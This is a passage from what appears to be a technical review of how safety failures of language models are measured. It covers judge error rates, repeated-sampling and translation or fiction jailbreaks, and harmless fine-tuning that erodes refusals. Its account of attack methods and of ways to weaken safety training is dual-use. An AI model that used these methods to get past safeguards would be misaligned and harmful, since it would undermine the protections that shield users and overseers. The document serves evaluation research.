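Suppose the failure rate p is 0.0005, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.005. Then about 50 of 100,000 answers are failures, and the judge flags 45 of them. It also flags about 500 safe answers, so about nine in ten flagged answers are false alarms.

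False alarms can make a mean shift look like variance compression. Here are the four imaginary prompts from earlier, as this judge would score them before and after fine-tuning divides all the odds by 50:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C | Prompt D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate before | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Observed rate before | 45% | 9.5% | 1.4% | 0.59% |
| True rate after | 2.0% | 0.22% | 0.020% | 0.002% |
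| Observed rate after | 2.3% | 0.70% | 0.52% | 0.50% |

The true gap in log-odds between A and D is 6.9 both times. The observed gap falls from 4.9 to 1.5 because no prompt can score below the false-positive rate. This limit also hides most of the improvement on prompts C and D.

Missed failures matter less if the judge misses the same share before and after fine-tuning. A sensitivity of 0.9 lowers every small measured failure probability by a tenth, which leaves their ratio unchanged. But if fine-tuning leaves mostly subtle failures that the judge overlooks, the tail will seem to have shrunk. *Catching One in Five*, a 2026 paper on agents that handle customer transactions, examines a judge that caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. It points out that when such a judge reports a rate of 0%, the true rate could be almost anything until people check the answers.

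Repeated attempts make false positives much more damaging. A false-positive rate of 0.001 would flag 63% of prompts at least once within 1,000 attempts, even if the model never failed. By the same arithmetic, if 80% of prompts have no flagged answer after 10,000 attempts each, a false-positive rate that is the same for every prompt can't be above about 0.00002.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) multiplied the success rates of jailbreaks by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are real failures. In one comparison, an attack that relies on drawing many samples had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest afterwards. The correction is rough, since a request with several flagged answers is more likely to have produced a real failure than a request with one.

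Severity scores have a similar problem. If ten answers all have a true severity of 50 and the judge's random errors have a standard deviation of 10, the worst-of-10 score will average about 65. Scoring the selected answer again would remove this bias, provided the new errors are independent of the first.

### The same requests under different judges

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much the judge can matter. They sent Llama 2 7B Chat 50 harmful requests in their original wording, 100 times each at temperature 0.8, and counted a request as successful if at least one answer passed the judge:

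| Judge | Successful requests |
|---|---|
| Keyword matching (no listed refusal phrase) | 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with written scoring instructions | 50% |
| Informal review by a person | about 42% |

In the main test, with one answer per request, all three automated judges gave a rate of 0% for the same model and requests. Some of the answers that passed in the repeated test were incoherent text containing words from the request. Keyword matching accepts such text because it contains no refusal.

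False-positive rates of 1.6% and 0.7% per answer would produce the 80% and 50% figures even if there were no real failures. The manual review agreed closely with the Qwen3 judge on the requests that the judge had counted as successes, so most of those were probably real. But the review relied on one author's subjective judgement, and nobody had validated the Qwen3 judge for this task. A separate scoring model also chose which answer the classifier saw, so the figures compare whole procedures, not just judges.

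No judge was always the strictest. Across three models, an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic succeeded 96% of the time under keyword matching and 2.7% under Qwen3. In many of the answers counted as successes, the model had only translated the request back into English. An attack that wraps requests in layers of fiction succeeded 0% of the time under the classifier and 37% under Qwen3. Some of these differences may reflect different definitions of success rather than mistakes.

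### Correcting the judge with human labels

If people label a sample of the answers, a developer can estimate both of the judge's error rates and solve the earlier equation for p:

Corrected rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it. The estimator requires a judge that flags real failures more often than safe answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds confidence intervals and a way to narrow them by choosing how to divide the human labels between types of answer.

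The correction works well for common failures but badly for rare ones. In the first example, the observed rate is 0.545%. If the judge flags five of 1,000 answers that people have labelled safe, a 95% interval for its false-positive rate runs from 0.16% to 1.2%. The corrected failure rate could then be from −0.7% to 0.43%, although the true rate is 0.05%. Reducing the corrected rate's standard error to a fifth of the true rate would take about 600,000 labelled safe answers.

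Negative corrected rates occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) uses a judge to check whether items that language models recommend exist in a catalogue. For a film catalogue, one of the judge's error rates was estimated from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

For rare failures, having people re-judge the flagged answers is more efficient. In the example, they would read about 545 of the 100,000 answers and find the 45 real failures. This removes the judge's false alarms but not its misses. If people also read 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged answers and found no failures, the upper bound on the share of unflagged answers that are failures would be 0.3%, or about 300 answers. Reading more of the answers that the judge nearly flagged, and weighting them to account for the extra sampling, would probably find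 the misses faster.

A cheaper way to reduce random false flags is to ask the same judge several times. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a jailbreak only if the judge flags it in every one of several independent verdicts. If a judge flags a safe answer at random 10% of the time, requiring three flags out of three reduces the chance of counting it as a jailbreak to 0.1%. The rule also reduces the chance of counting a real failure that the judge flags 90% of the time to 73%. It doesn't correct errors the judge makes every time, so the paper goes too far in calling an answer the judge flags every time "genuinely harmful".

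A comparison of two versions of a model needs human labels from both. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the bias that results from estimating a judge's error rates once and applying them to two models. The bias grows as the judge's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate gets smaller. On a set of biology questions, this difference was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Applying the same correction to both models produced a confident estimate of the difference between them with the wrong sign.

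Safety fine-tuning could easily change the judge's error rates, because it changes how the model words its refusals. Suppose clearer refusals lower the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 0.2%, and the true failure rate after fine-tuning is 0.05%. Correcting for the old false-positive rate would give an estimated failure rate of −0.3%, and the developer might conclude that no failures remained.

In an extreme case, reported in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on science questions with one-letter answers. The model then answered many safety prompts with a single character too, and the judge, Llama Guard 3, flagged many of those characters as unsafe. The measured rate of unsafe answers rose from 27% for the starting model to 49% for the most accurate fine-tuned version, and at least part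 of that rise probably came from the judge. They recommend reporting how coherent the answers are alongside any safety score.

### Temperature and discarded tokens

Temperature can change the spread between prompts as well as the average. In the earlier example with two possible first words, halving the temperature doubles every prompt's log-odds of "Sure", which also doubles the spread. If a developer tested the starting model at temperature 0.7 and the fine-tuned one at 1, the spread would appear to shrink by 30% even if fine-tuning had done nothing. The spread for whole answers may not scale this way, but the example gives a reason to test both models at the same temperature.

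The effect of temperature varies across real models. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on harmless general instructions, which tends to weaken safety training. They then measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each model fulfilled. For the Llama models, the average share was always higher at temperature 0.7 than at 0. For the Mistral models, temperature made no clear difference. Even for Llama, the ranges across repeated fine-tunes overlapped so much that a study with only one fine-tune might have reached the opposite conclusion.

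Settings that discard improbable tokens can remove rare failures altogether. At temperature 0.7, Fraser and colleagues used min-p sampling with a value of 0.1, which drops any token less than a tenth as probable as the most probable one. In the two-word example at temperature 1, "Sure" is about 55 times less probable than "Sorry", so this setting would cut the chance of "Sure" from 1.8% to zero. A developer who turned it on between two tests would see what looks like a large improvement in rare failures. Users who turned it off would still get these failures, so Fraser and colleagues recommend testing every setting available to users.

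### Variation between fine-tuning runs

A random seed determines some choices in fine-tuning, such as the order of the training examples. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned each model five times on each of two datasets, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, a Llama model fine-tuned for four passes through the data fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another.

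Some of that nine-point gap is sampling noise. With 440 requests and one answer each, noise alone would produce an average gap of at most about five points between the highest and lowest of five results. The nine-point gap is also the largest among 20 combinations of model, dataset and training length. However, the runs still differed at temperature 0, where sampling noise should be close to zero.

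A developer can test a particular checkpoint (a saved version of the model) to see whether it is safe to release, but a claim that a training method improves the tail covers all the checkpoints the method could produce, of which one checkpoint is only a single sample. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of three points, a comparison of two methods with one run each has a standard error of 4.2 points, even with unlimited prompts and answers. The developer also can't estimate the variation between runs from one run per method. With five runs of each, the standard error falls to 1.9 points.

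The same problem affects the paired log-odds model, where the residual describes how much a prompt departs from the general pattern. With only one fine-tune, the residual combines effects of the method that would recur in every run with chance effects of that run. If the two are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.5, the residual has a standard deviation of about 0.7, and half its variance comes from chance effects that would differ in the next run. Some prompts that produce undesired behaviour in one fine-tune would then fail to do so in another made the same way, while other prompts would succeed. Fitting several fine-tunes together, with a separate term for each combination of prompt and run, would separate the recurring effects from the chance ones.

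Picking the best of many checkpoints introduces another bias. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with SafeLoRA, one of the defences described earlier, using 20 checkpoints per method for every model and dataset. They picked the most accurate checkpoint for ordinary fine-tuning, but in one version of the results they picked the SafeLoRA checkpoint with the lowest harm score. If all 20 checkpoints had the same 5% chance of failing on each of the 1,840 prompts, the lowest of their scores would average about 4%. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and reporting its score on another would avoid this bias. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also reported results for SafeLoRA's most accurate checkpoints, which make a fairer comparison.

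### Benchmarks that disagree

The same fine-tuning can lower a model's rate of unsafe answers on one prompt set and raise it on another. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested it on several safety benchmarks with the same judge. By the end of training, the model gave unsafe answers much less often than the starting model on SORRY-Bench, which has 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories, but more often on 500 clearly harmful prompts from BeaverTails.

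A change in the spread can produce both results, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. Suppose fine-tuning follows the paired model with a shift of −1, a slope of 0.7 and no residual. Prompts that failed 10% of the time before fine-tuning would then fail 7.3% of the time, and prompts that failed 0.1% of the time would fail 0.29% of the time. The same variance compression would therefore show up as fewer failures on a benchmark of difficult prompts and more failures on a benchmark of easy ones.

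Alternatively, fine-tuning may have affected some subjects differently from others. To separate these explanations, an analyst could sample each prompt repeatedly and let the shift vary between benchmarks. If prompts with the same starting failure probability still change by different amounts on the two benchmarks, the slope alone can't explain the disagreement. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compare only the overall rates, so their results are consistent with both explanations.

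The choice of judge can also reverse a trend. For some fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, the share of answers that Llama Guard classified as unsafe fell during training, while the share that another judge classified as complying with the request rose. A model can comply without giving harmful help, so both judges may be right.

### Different wordings of the same request

Each benchmark prompt is one of many ways to ask for the same thing. Angell and colleagues had xAI's Grok 3 write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, without asking for jailbreaks. They estimated the failure probabilities by importance sampling, and rewording a request often changed the estimate by several orders of magnitude. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million, but it was 19% for a rewording that asked how such beliefs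 could be "most potently spread".

As a check on these estimates, they drew 100 ordinary answers to the original and riskiest wordings of 100 requests. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful answer:

| Model | Original wording | Riskiest of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17% | 64% |

The comparison doesn't show that rewordings are riskier on average. If the log-odds of a request's wordings followed a normal distribution, the highest of 25 would be about two standard deviations above the mean, and the original would usually be much closer to the mean. Some rewordings also changed the request's meaning, which may account for part of the measured sensitivity. For example, one original asks for household cleaners with which to poison a neighbour's dog, while its rewording asks which cleaners "might poison"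 the dog, which a worried neighbour could ask.

The experiment still matters a great deal for before-and-after tests. If a developer adds the prompts that failed in testing to the safety training data, the model may become much safer on those exact wordings but not on other wordings of the same requests. Retesting the original prompts would then suggest that training had lowered the tail, even though an attacker could still get the undesired behaviour by rephrasing. A better test would keep several wordings of each request out of the training data and try them on the model before and after training.

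Rewordings do not count as new requests, however. Angell and colleagues found that the failure probabilities of 30% of their 7,725 reworded prompts gave a good forecast of the highest failure probabilities among the other 70%. Because they split the prompts at random, most requests had wordings in both groups. Forecasting failures on entirely new requests would be harder. To test that, the split should keep all wordings of a request in the same group, as with clustered errors.

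### What to keep the same and what to disclose

A before-and-after test should give both versions of the model exactly the same prompts and hidden instructions, with the same temperature, rules for discarding tokens and maximum answer length. It should also use the same judge version, judge instructions and threshold, the same number of answers, and the same rule, if any, for selecting among them. If the provider changes one of these settings, the developer should rerun the earlier version instead of reusing its old results.

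The people who check the judge should not know which version of the model wrote an answer or what the judge decided. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that displaying the judge's verdict on the labelling form could have biased the labels towards it. Nguyen and colleagues advise against scoring the final results with the same judge that guided an attack. The final judge should also differ from any judge that supplied the reward during fine-tuning.

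A report should give the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate for each version, with the number of human labels behind each figure, and state how many flagged answers people confirmed. It should list every training run and checkpoint the developer tested, with separate results for each run and benchmark. The developer should keep all the answers, including the safe ones, so other researchers can apply a better judge later. If publishing harmful answers would be dangerous, the developer could publish the verdicts for each prompt and give vetted researchers access to the text.

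## What measurements of fine-tuned models have found

Some researchers sampled thousands of answers per prompt from models that had already finished safety training. Others compared a model before and after a stage of training, but looked mostly at averages. The studies below all use open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and none combines such heavy sampling with a comparison before and after safety training.

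### Rare failures that remain after safety training

Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from five safety-trained models. The requests come from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, and contain no jailbreaks. The researchers sampled at temperature 1 and also recorded one answer per request under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. The table gives the share of requests that drew a harmful answer:

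| Model | One answer, greedy decoding | At least one of 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to five of the 313 requests with greedy decoding, but with repeated sampling it gave at least one harmful answer to nearly three quarters of them. Even Olmo 3 7B, the safest of the five models on this test, answered one request harmfully with greedy decoding and 56 with repeated sampling.

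Neither column gives the mean failure rate at temperature 1, because one uses greedy decoding and the last counts a request only once however often it fails. By the limits given in the first section, a figure of 74% within 10,000 attempts is compatible with a mean failure rate as low as 0.013%, or about one answer in 7,400. The mean would be that low only if every request were equally risky.

Requests seem to differ a lot in how likely they are to get a harmful answer. In the smaller test described in the previous section, Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of requests within 100 attempts. If those requests are typical, well over half of all requests have a chance of failure between about one in 100 and one in 10,000. A test with five or ten answers per request would miss nearly all of these failures.

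For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 17% within 100 attempts and 64% within 10,000. Qwen therefore seems to have more requests that fail fairly often, and Llama more that fail rarely. This would explain why they swapped places in the safety ranking after about 1,000 samples per request.

False alarms could account for some of the rarest failures. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 7,400, that alone would produce Llama's 74%. The Olmo result makes this less likely. About 82% of requests to Olmo had no flagged answer, so if the judge's false-positive rate were the same for both models, false alarms could affect only about 18% of the requests to Llama. However, the judge may make more mistakes on one model's wording than on another's.

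Some of the failures are also fairly mild. In one answer that just reached the threshold of 0.75, Llama 3.1 8B warned that making a fake passport is illegal, then outlined the general steps.

The researchers sampled only finished models, so their results can't be used to tell whether safety training shifted the mean, compressed the variance or clipped the tail. Safety training may have made these failures a thousand times rarer or barely affected them. The five models also differ in size and pretraining, so the gap between Llama and Olmo doesn't show which developer's safety training worked better.

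### Failures that greedy decoding hides

Greedy decoding can also miss failures that are quite common. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) studied unlearning, a kind of fine-tuning meant to make a model forget particular information. In one test, they used a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books. Under greedy decoding, the model seemed to have forgotten the answers to questions about the books, but it gave some of them when sampled.

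For 38% of the questions, the 99% upper bound on the chance of a leak was above 10%. With the study's usual 1,024 answers per question, the bound exceeds 10% only if about 80 answers (8%) or more contain leaks. At that rate, a sample of just ten answers would contain at least one leak more than half the time.

The Harry Potter test counted an answer as a leak if it contained the right keyword, which a model could produce by guessing. A second test avoided this problem by using facts about invented authors. The researchers taught Phi-1.5, a small model, to forget some of these facts and scored each answer by its overlap with the true one. On one question, pairs of unlearning methods with identical scores under greedy decoding had very different distributions of scores across 1,024 sampled answers.

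Scholten and colleagues found a similar gap on 100 harmful requests, where Phi-1.5, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B Instruct looked safer under greedy decoding than under sampling. This is weak evidence about safety training because Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, describe the same Mistral model as having no explicit safety training.

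The sampling settings may also have hidden some rare leaks. At each step, the software sampled only from the most probable tokens that together made up 90% of the probability, which can remove rare failures altogether.

Scholten and colleagues also propose statistical bounds for such tests. For yes-or-no leaks, the 99% upper bound after 1,024 answers with no leak is 0.45%. For graded scores, the bound is the observed share of answers above a chosen score, plus a margin of

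√(ln(1/α) / (2n))

where n is the number of answers and α is the accepted chance of error. With 1,024 answers and α = 0.01, the margin is 4.7 percentage points. Even a perfect result could not show that severe leaks occur in less than 4.7% of answers. The margin is wide because the bound holds for every possible threshold at once. An analyst who chooses one threshold in advance can treat the scores as yes-or-no verdicts and use the tighter bound.

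### Training that makes answers less varied

To reduce leaks, Scholten and colleagues trained the model to give less varied answers. They measured variety by entropy, which for one token is −Σ q_i log q_i, where q_i is the probability of token i. Entropy is zero when a single token has all the probability, and highest when every token is equally likely. They minimised

unlearning loss + λ_f × entropy on questions to forget + λ_r × entropy on other questions

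The weight λ_f is positive, so training makes the model's answers more predictable on the questions it is meant to forget. The weight λ_r is slightly negative, which keeps answers to other questions varied.

As λ_f increased, the standard deviation of the leak score across sampled answers approached zero. The effect on general ability was small and inconsistent. Raising λ_f from 0 to 1 lowered the utility score from 0.503 to 0.492 when the model was trained to forget a tenth of the data, and from 0.503 to 0.469 when it was trained to forget a twentieth. The full method also sets the temperature to zero whenever the model's average confidence in its tokens exceeds 0.9, but anyone running the model themselves could skip this step.

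This training reduces the variation between answers to the same prompt, so it isn't variance compression, which reduces differences between prompts. The training could even increase those differences, because lowering entropy has much the same effect as lowering the temperature. In the earlier two-word example, halving the temperature cuts a failure probability of 10% to 1.2% but raises one of 60% to 69%. Reducing variety makes failures rarer if the most probable answer is already safe and more common if it isn't, so the method relies on the unlearning loss to change the most probable answer first.

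### Frequency and severity under attack

Fewer studies have examined how severe the remaining failures are. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, recorded severity scores during automated attacks on four open models with 100 harmful requests. The scores fell roughly into three groups: refusals below 0.1, incomplete or irrelevant answers between about 0.3 and 0.5, and harmful answers above 0.5.

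As the most effective attack on Llama 3.1 8B progressed, the model refused less often, but its compliant answers were no more likely than before to be highly harmful. This shows that the chance of compliance can change a lot while the severity of compliant answers stays about the same. It doesn't show how safety training affects severity, because an attack changes the prompt rather than the model.

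The study also shows how much the results of repeated attempts can differ between models that look similar on one attempt. Under the same attack, these shares of requests drew an answer with a severity above 0.5:

| Model | Within 1 attempt | Within 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B with a defence called circuit breakers | 2% | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B trained to refuse partway through an answer | 4% | 52% |

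Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 on one attempt but less safe over 50. The two defended models differ by two percentage points on one attempt but by 41 over 50. If all requests were equally risky, mean failure rates of 2% and 4% per attempt would rise to 64% and 87% within 50 attempts. The model with circuit breakers falls far below this upper limit, which suggests that its failures are concentrated on a few requests. The Llama 2 model's failures seem to be spread over many more.

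The one-attempt figures for the defended models are imprecise because they come from only two and four failures in 100 requests. The models also started from different versions of Llama, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either defence. It does show that two models with low average failure rates can have very different failure rates after repeated attempts.

The Llama 2 model was trained with a method that Qi and colleagues designed to make refusals last beyond the first few tokens. A version of the attack meant to make the first word of an answer less predictable also succeeded against this model, on 55% of requests within 50 attempts. Beyer and colleagues suggest that the training may have covered only one kind of harmful opening, while this version of the attack produced a wider range. If so, the training removed the failures it covered but left others in place.

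### Severity across stages of training

Orgad and colleagues provide a more direct comparison of a model before and after training. They tested versions of Olmo 3 7B saved after successive training stages. To draw harmful answers from every version, they supplied the opening words of a compliant answer. They then tested the chat versions again after disabling refusals, by setting to zero the weights that contributed most to them. A judge rated each answer from 0 to 1 for how much it would help with the harmful request:

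| Version of Olmo 3 7B | Mean severity, opening supplied | Mean severity, opening supplied and refusals disabled |
|---|---|---|
| First stage of pretraining | 0.70 | not tested |
| Last stage of pretraining | 0.67 | not tested |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| After direct preference optimization | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.45 | 0.62 |

Direct preference optimization cut mean severity by about half, from 0.59 to 0.28. With refusals disabled, however, the model scored 0.64 after this stage, slightly higher than before it. The improvement therefore seems to have come from the model refusing more often, and there is no sign that the training made compliant answers milder.

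The other model families show a similar pattern. With the opening supplied, Qwen2.5 14B scored 0.59 as a pretrained model, 0.17 as a chat model and 0.64 as a chat model with refusals disabled. The corresponding scores for Llama 3.1 8B were 0.66, 0.58 and 0.79.

The method could hide a real reduction in severity, because the researchers removed the number of weights that gave the highest severity score on validation prompts. This may have pushed all the chat models close to their maximum severity.

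Refusal phrases were also a poor guide to how harmful an answer was. Between preference training and reinforcement learning, the share of Olmo answers with a refusal or a warning rose from 79% to 87%, yet the mean severity rose from 0.28 to 0.45. The 13% of answers without such language could contribute at most 0.13 to the mean, so answers that did refuse or warn must have averaged at least 0.37. Many of them probably gave a warning and then helped anyway.

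These before-and-after comparisons report only the mean severity over all prompts, so they can't show whether preference training reduced severity equally on every prompt or left it unchanged on a few. Entesari and Fazlyab's test, described earlier, has the same limitation because it uses one answer per prompt. Angell and colleagues took enough samples from the finished Olmo model to estimate many of its failure probabilities, but they did not sample the earlier versions. None of these studies estimates the distribution of failure probabilities on the same prompts before and after safety training.

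### Changes beneath refusal

Orgad and colleagues do find evidence that safety training changes more than a model's habit of refusing. They looked for individual weights that help produce harmful answers but matter little for ordinary tasks. For each weight W, they calculated

W × ∂L/∂W

where L is the negative log-probability of a harmful answer. A negative result means that setting the weight to zero should make the harmful answer less likely. They removed the weights with the most negative results, except those that were important for harmless instructions.

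Removing between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights was enough to greatly reduce harmful answers, even with refusals disabled. In a model with 8 billion parameters, that is roughly 40,000 to 80,000 weights. The table gives the mean severity with refusals disabled, for the best result at each limit on lost accuracy in a trivia test:

| Model | Before removal | After losing at most 5 points of accuracy | After losing at most 10 points |
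|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Olmo 3 7B after supervised fine-tuning | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Olmo 3 7B after direct preference optimization | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Olmo 3 7B after reinforcement learning | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Before the removal, the three Olmo versions were about equally harmful. Afterwards, the two with preference training were far less harmful than the third. Preference training seems to have made the ability to write harmful answers depend more on a small set of weights that are not needed for other tasks. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that it would take a controlled experiment to show whether this training method or something else about the same stage caused the change.

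Two control experiments support the claim that these particular weights matter. Removing random weights of similar size from the same parts of the model had almost no effect. Removing the next-highest-ranked weights reduced severity less, especially in the Qwen models.

Refusals depended on a small part of the network. Removing refusal-related weights from five to seven consecutive layers had about the same effect as removing them throughout the model. No similarly short range of layers was enough to suppress harmful answers, so the ability to produce them seems to be spread across more of the network.

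Different kinds of harmful output also depended on many of the same weights. For example, removing the weights identified from requests about malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. If ordinary safety training acts on these shared weights, it could lower the failure probabilities of unrelated requests together, as a mean shift would. The experiments don't test this because they did not measure changes for individual prompts.

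The low scores appeared only after the researchers removed the weights. Without that step, the chat models scored between 0.60 and 0.79 with refusals disabled, so the results also don't show that safety training itself reduced the severity of harmful answers. The training may only have made harmful behaviour easier to remove.

Even removing these weights did not erase the underlying knowledge. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored the models' ability to give harmful answers, although some of the new answers resembled harmful advice but lacked usable detail. Before that fine-tuning, models with both refusals and these weights removed often produced incoherent text, which partly explains their low severity scores.

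The removal also had side effects that the standard benchmarks largely missed. Llama 3.1 8B refused 2% of harmless questions about personal finance before the removal and 70% afterwards. The Qwen models still answered most of these questions, but often apologised first. A trivia test was unlikely to detect these changes, because finance is close to topics that models learn to refuse.

One of the study's tests scored the severity of the worst of three answers to each request. On 400 harmful requests with no added examples, the average score for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.080 to 0.001 after the removal. When the prompt included 256 examples of compliance, the average fell from 0.425 only to 0.239. Researchers would need the averages over all three answers to tell whether the most severe answers improved more than the rest.

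### Fine-tuning that weakens safety

Later fine-tuning can undo safety training even when the new data are harmless. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) attribute this to a general loss of the tendency to refuse. They altered harmless instructions so that a safety-trained model would tend to refuse them, then paired them with the original helpful answers. A model that learns to answer these instructions may also become more willing to answer harmful ones.

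They first compared two ways of adding refusal-provoking words to harmless instructions. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B refused 94% of the instructions when four such words were added at the end, and 91% when the same words were scattered through the text. The two versions therefore required almost the same change in behaviour.

After fine-tuning, the researchers tested the models on 520 harmful requests and counted any answer without a refusal phrase as compliance. The model trained with words at the end complied with 5% of the requests, while the one trained with scattered words complied with 69%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to ignore words in a predictable place without changing how it treats other requests. They think a model can't do this when the words are scattered, so it becomes less likely to refuse in general.

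The largest rise in harmful compliance required both frequent refusals before fine-tuning and scattered words. With a single word at the start, the model refused every instruction before fine-tuning but complied with only 13% of harmful requests afterwards. With a single scattered word, it refused 33% of instructions before fine-tuning and complied with 11% of harmful requests afterwards.

Each condition had only one training run. The 64-point difference between 5% and 69% is much larger than both its sampling error, which is about four points either way, and the variation between runs that Fraser and colleagues found. That difference is therefore probably real, but differences of a few points between other conditions may not be. The count also relies on detecting refusal phrases, a method that Nguyen and colleagues' tests showed can be unreliable.

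Results also depend on when during training the model is tested. In a related experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, harmful compliance rose early in training and then partly fell back. It fell back almost completely when the words were at the end, and less when they were scattered. Testing only the final checkpoint would not have shown the early rise.

In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues rewrote whole instructions instead of adding words. They discarded any instruction or answer that a classifier judged harmful, which removed about 8.7% of the examples. Fine-tuning on the rest made three models more harmful on three safety benchmarks, and the effect grew with the share of rewritten examples in the data.

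The explanation resembles a mean shift in reverse, in which fine-tuning raises the odds that the model answers a harmful request by a similar factor for every request. If that factor were 50, a request the model had answered 0.1% of the time would be answered 4.8% of the time, and one it had answered 10% of the time would be answered 85% of the time. An average compliance rate can't confirm this pattern, because it doesn't show how compliance varies across requests.

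Orgad and colleagues also found that harmless fine-tuning made models more harmful. After one pass through Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, Llama 3.1 8B had a mean severity of 0.30 on harmful requests with no jailbreak. The score was 0.036 when the researchers removed the weights for harmful answers before fine-tuning. The corresponding scores for Qwen2.5 32B were 0.22 and 0.15, so removing the weights protected it much less.

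A model fine-tuned on bad advice in one narrow field may begin to give misaligned answers in unrelated fields. Removing the weights for harmful answers, which protected against harmful requests, did not prevent this, but removing a different set of weights chosen for the purpose reduced it. A fall in one kind of failure is therefore not good evidence about the tail of another.
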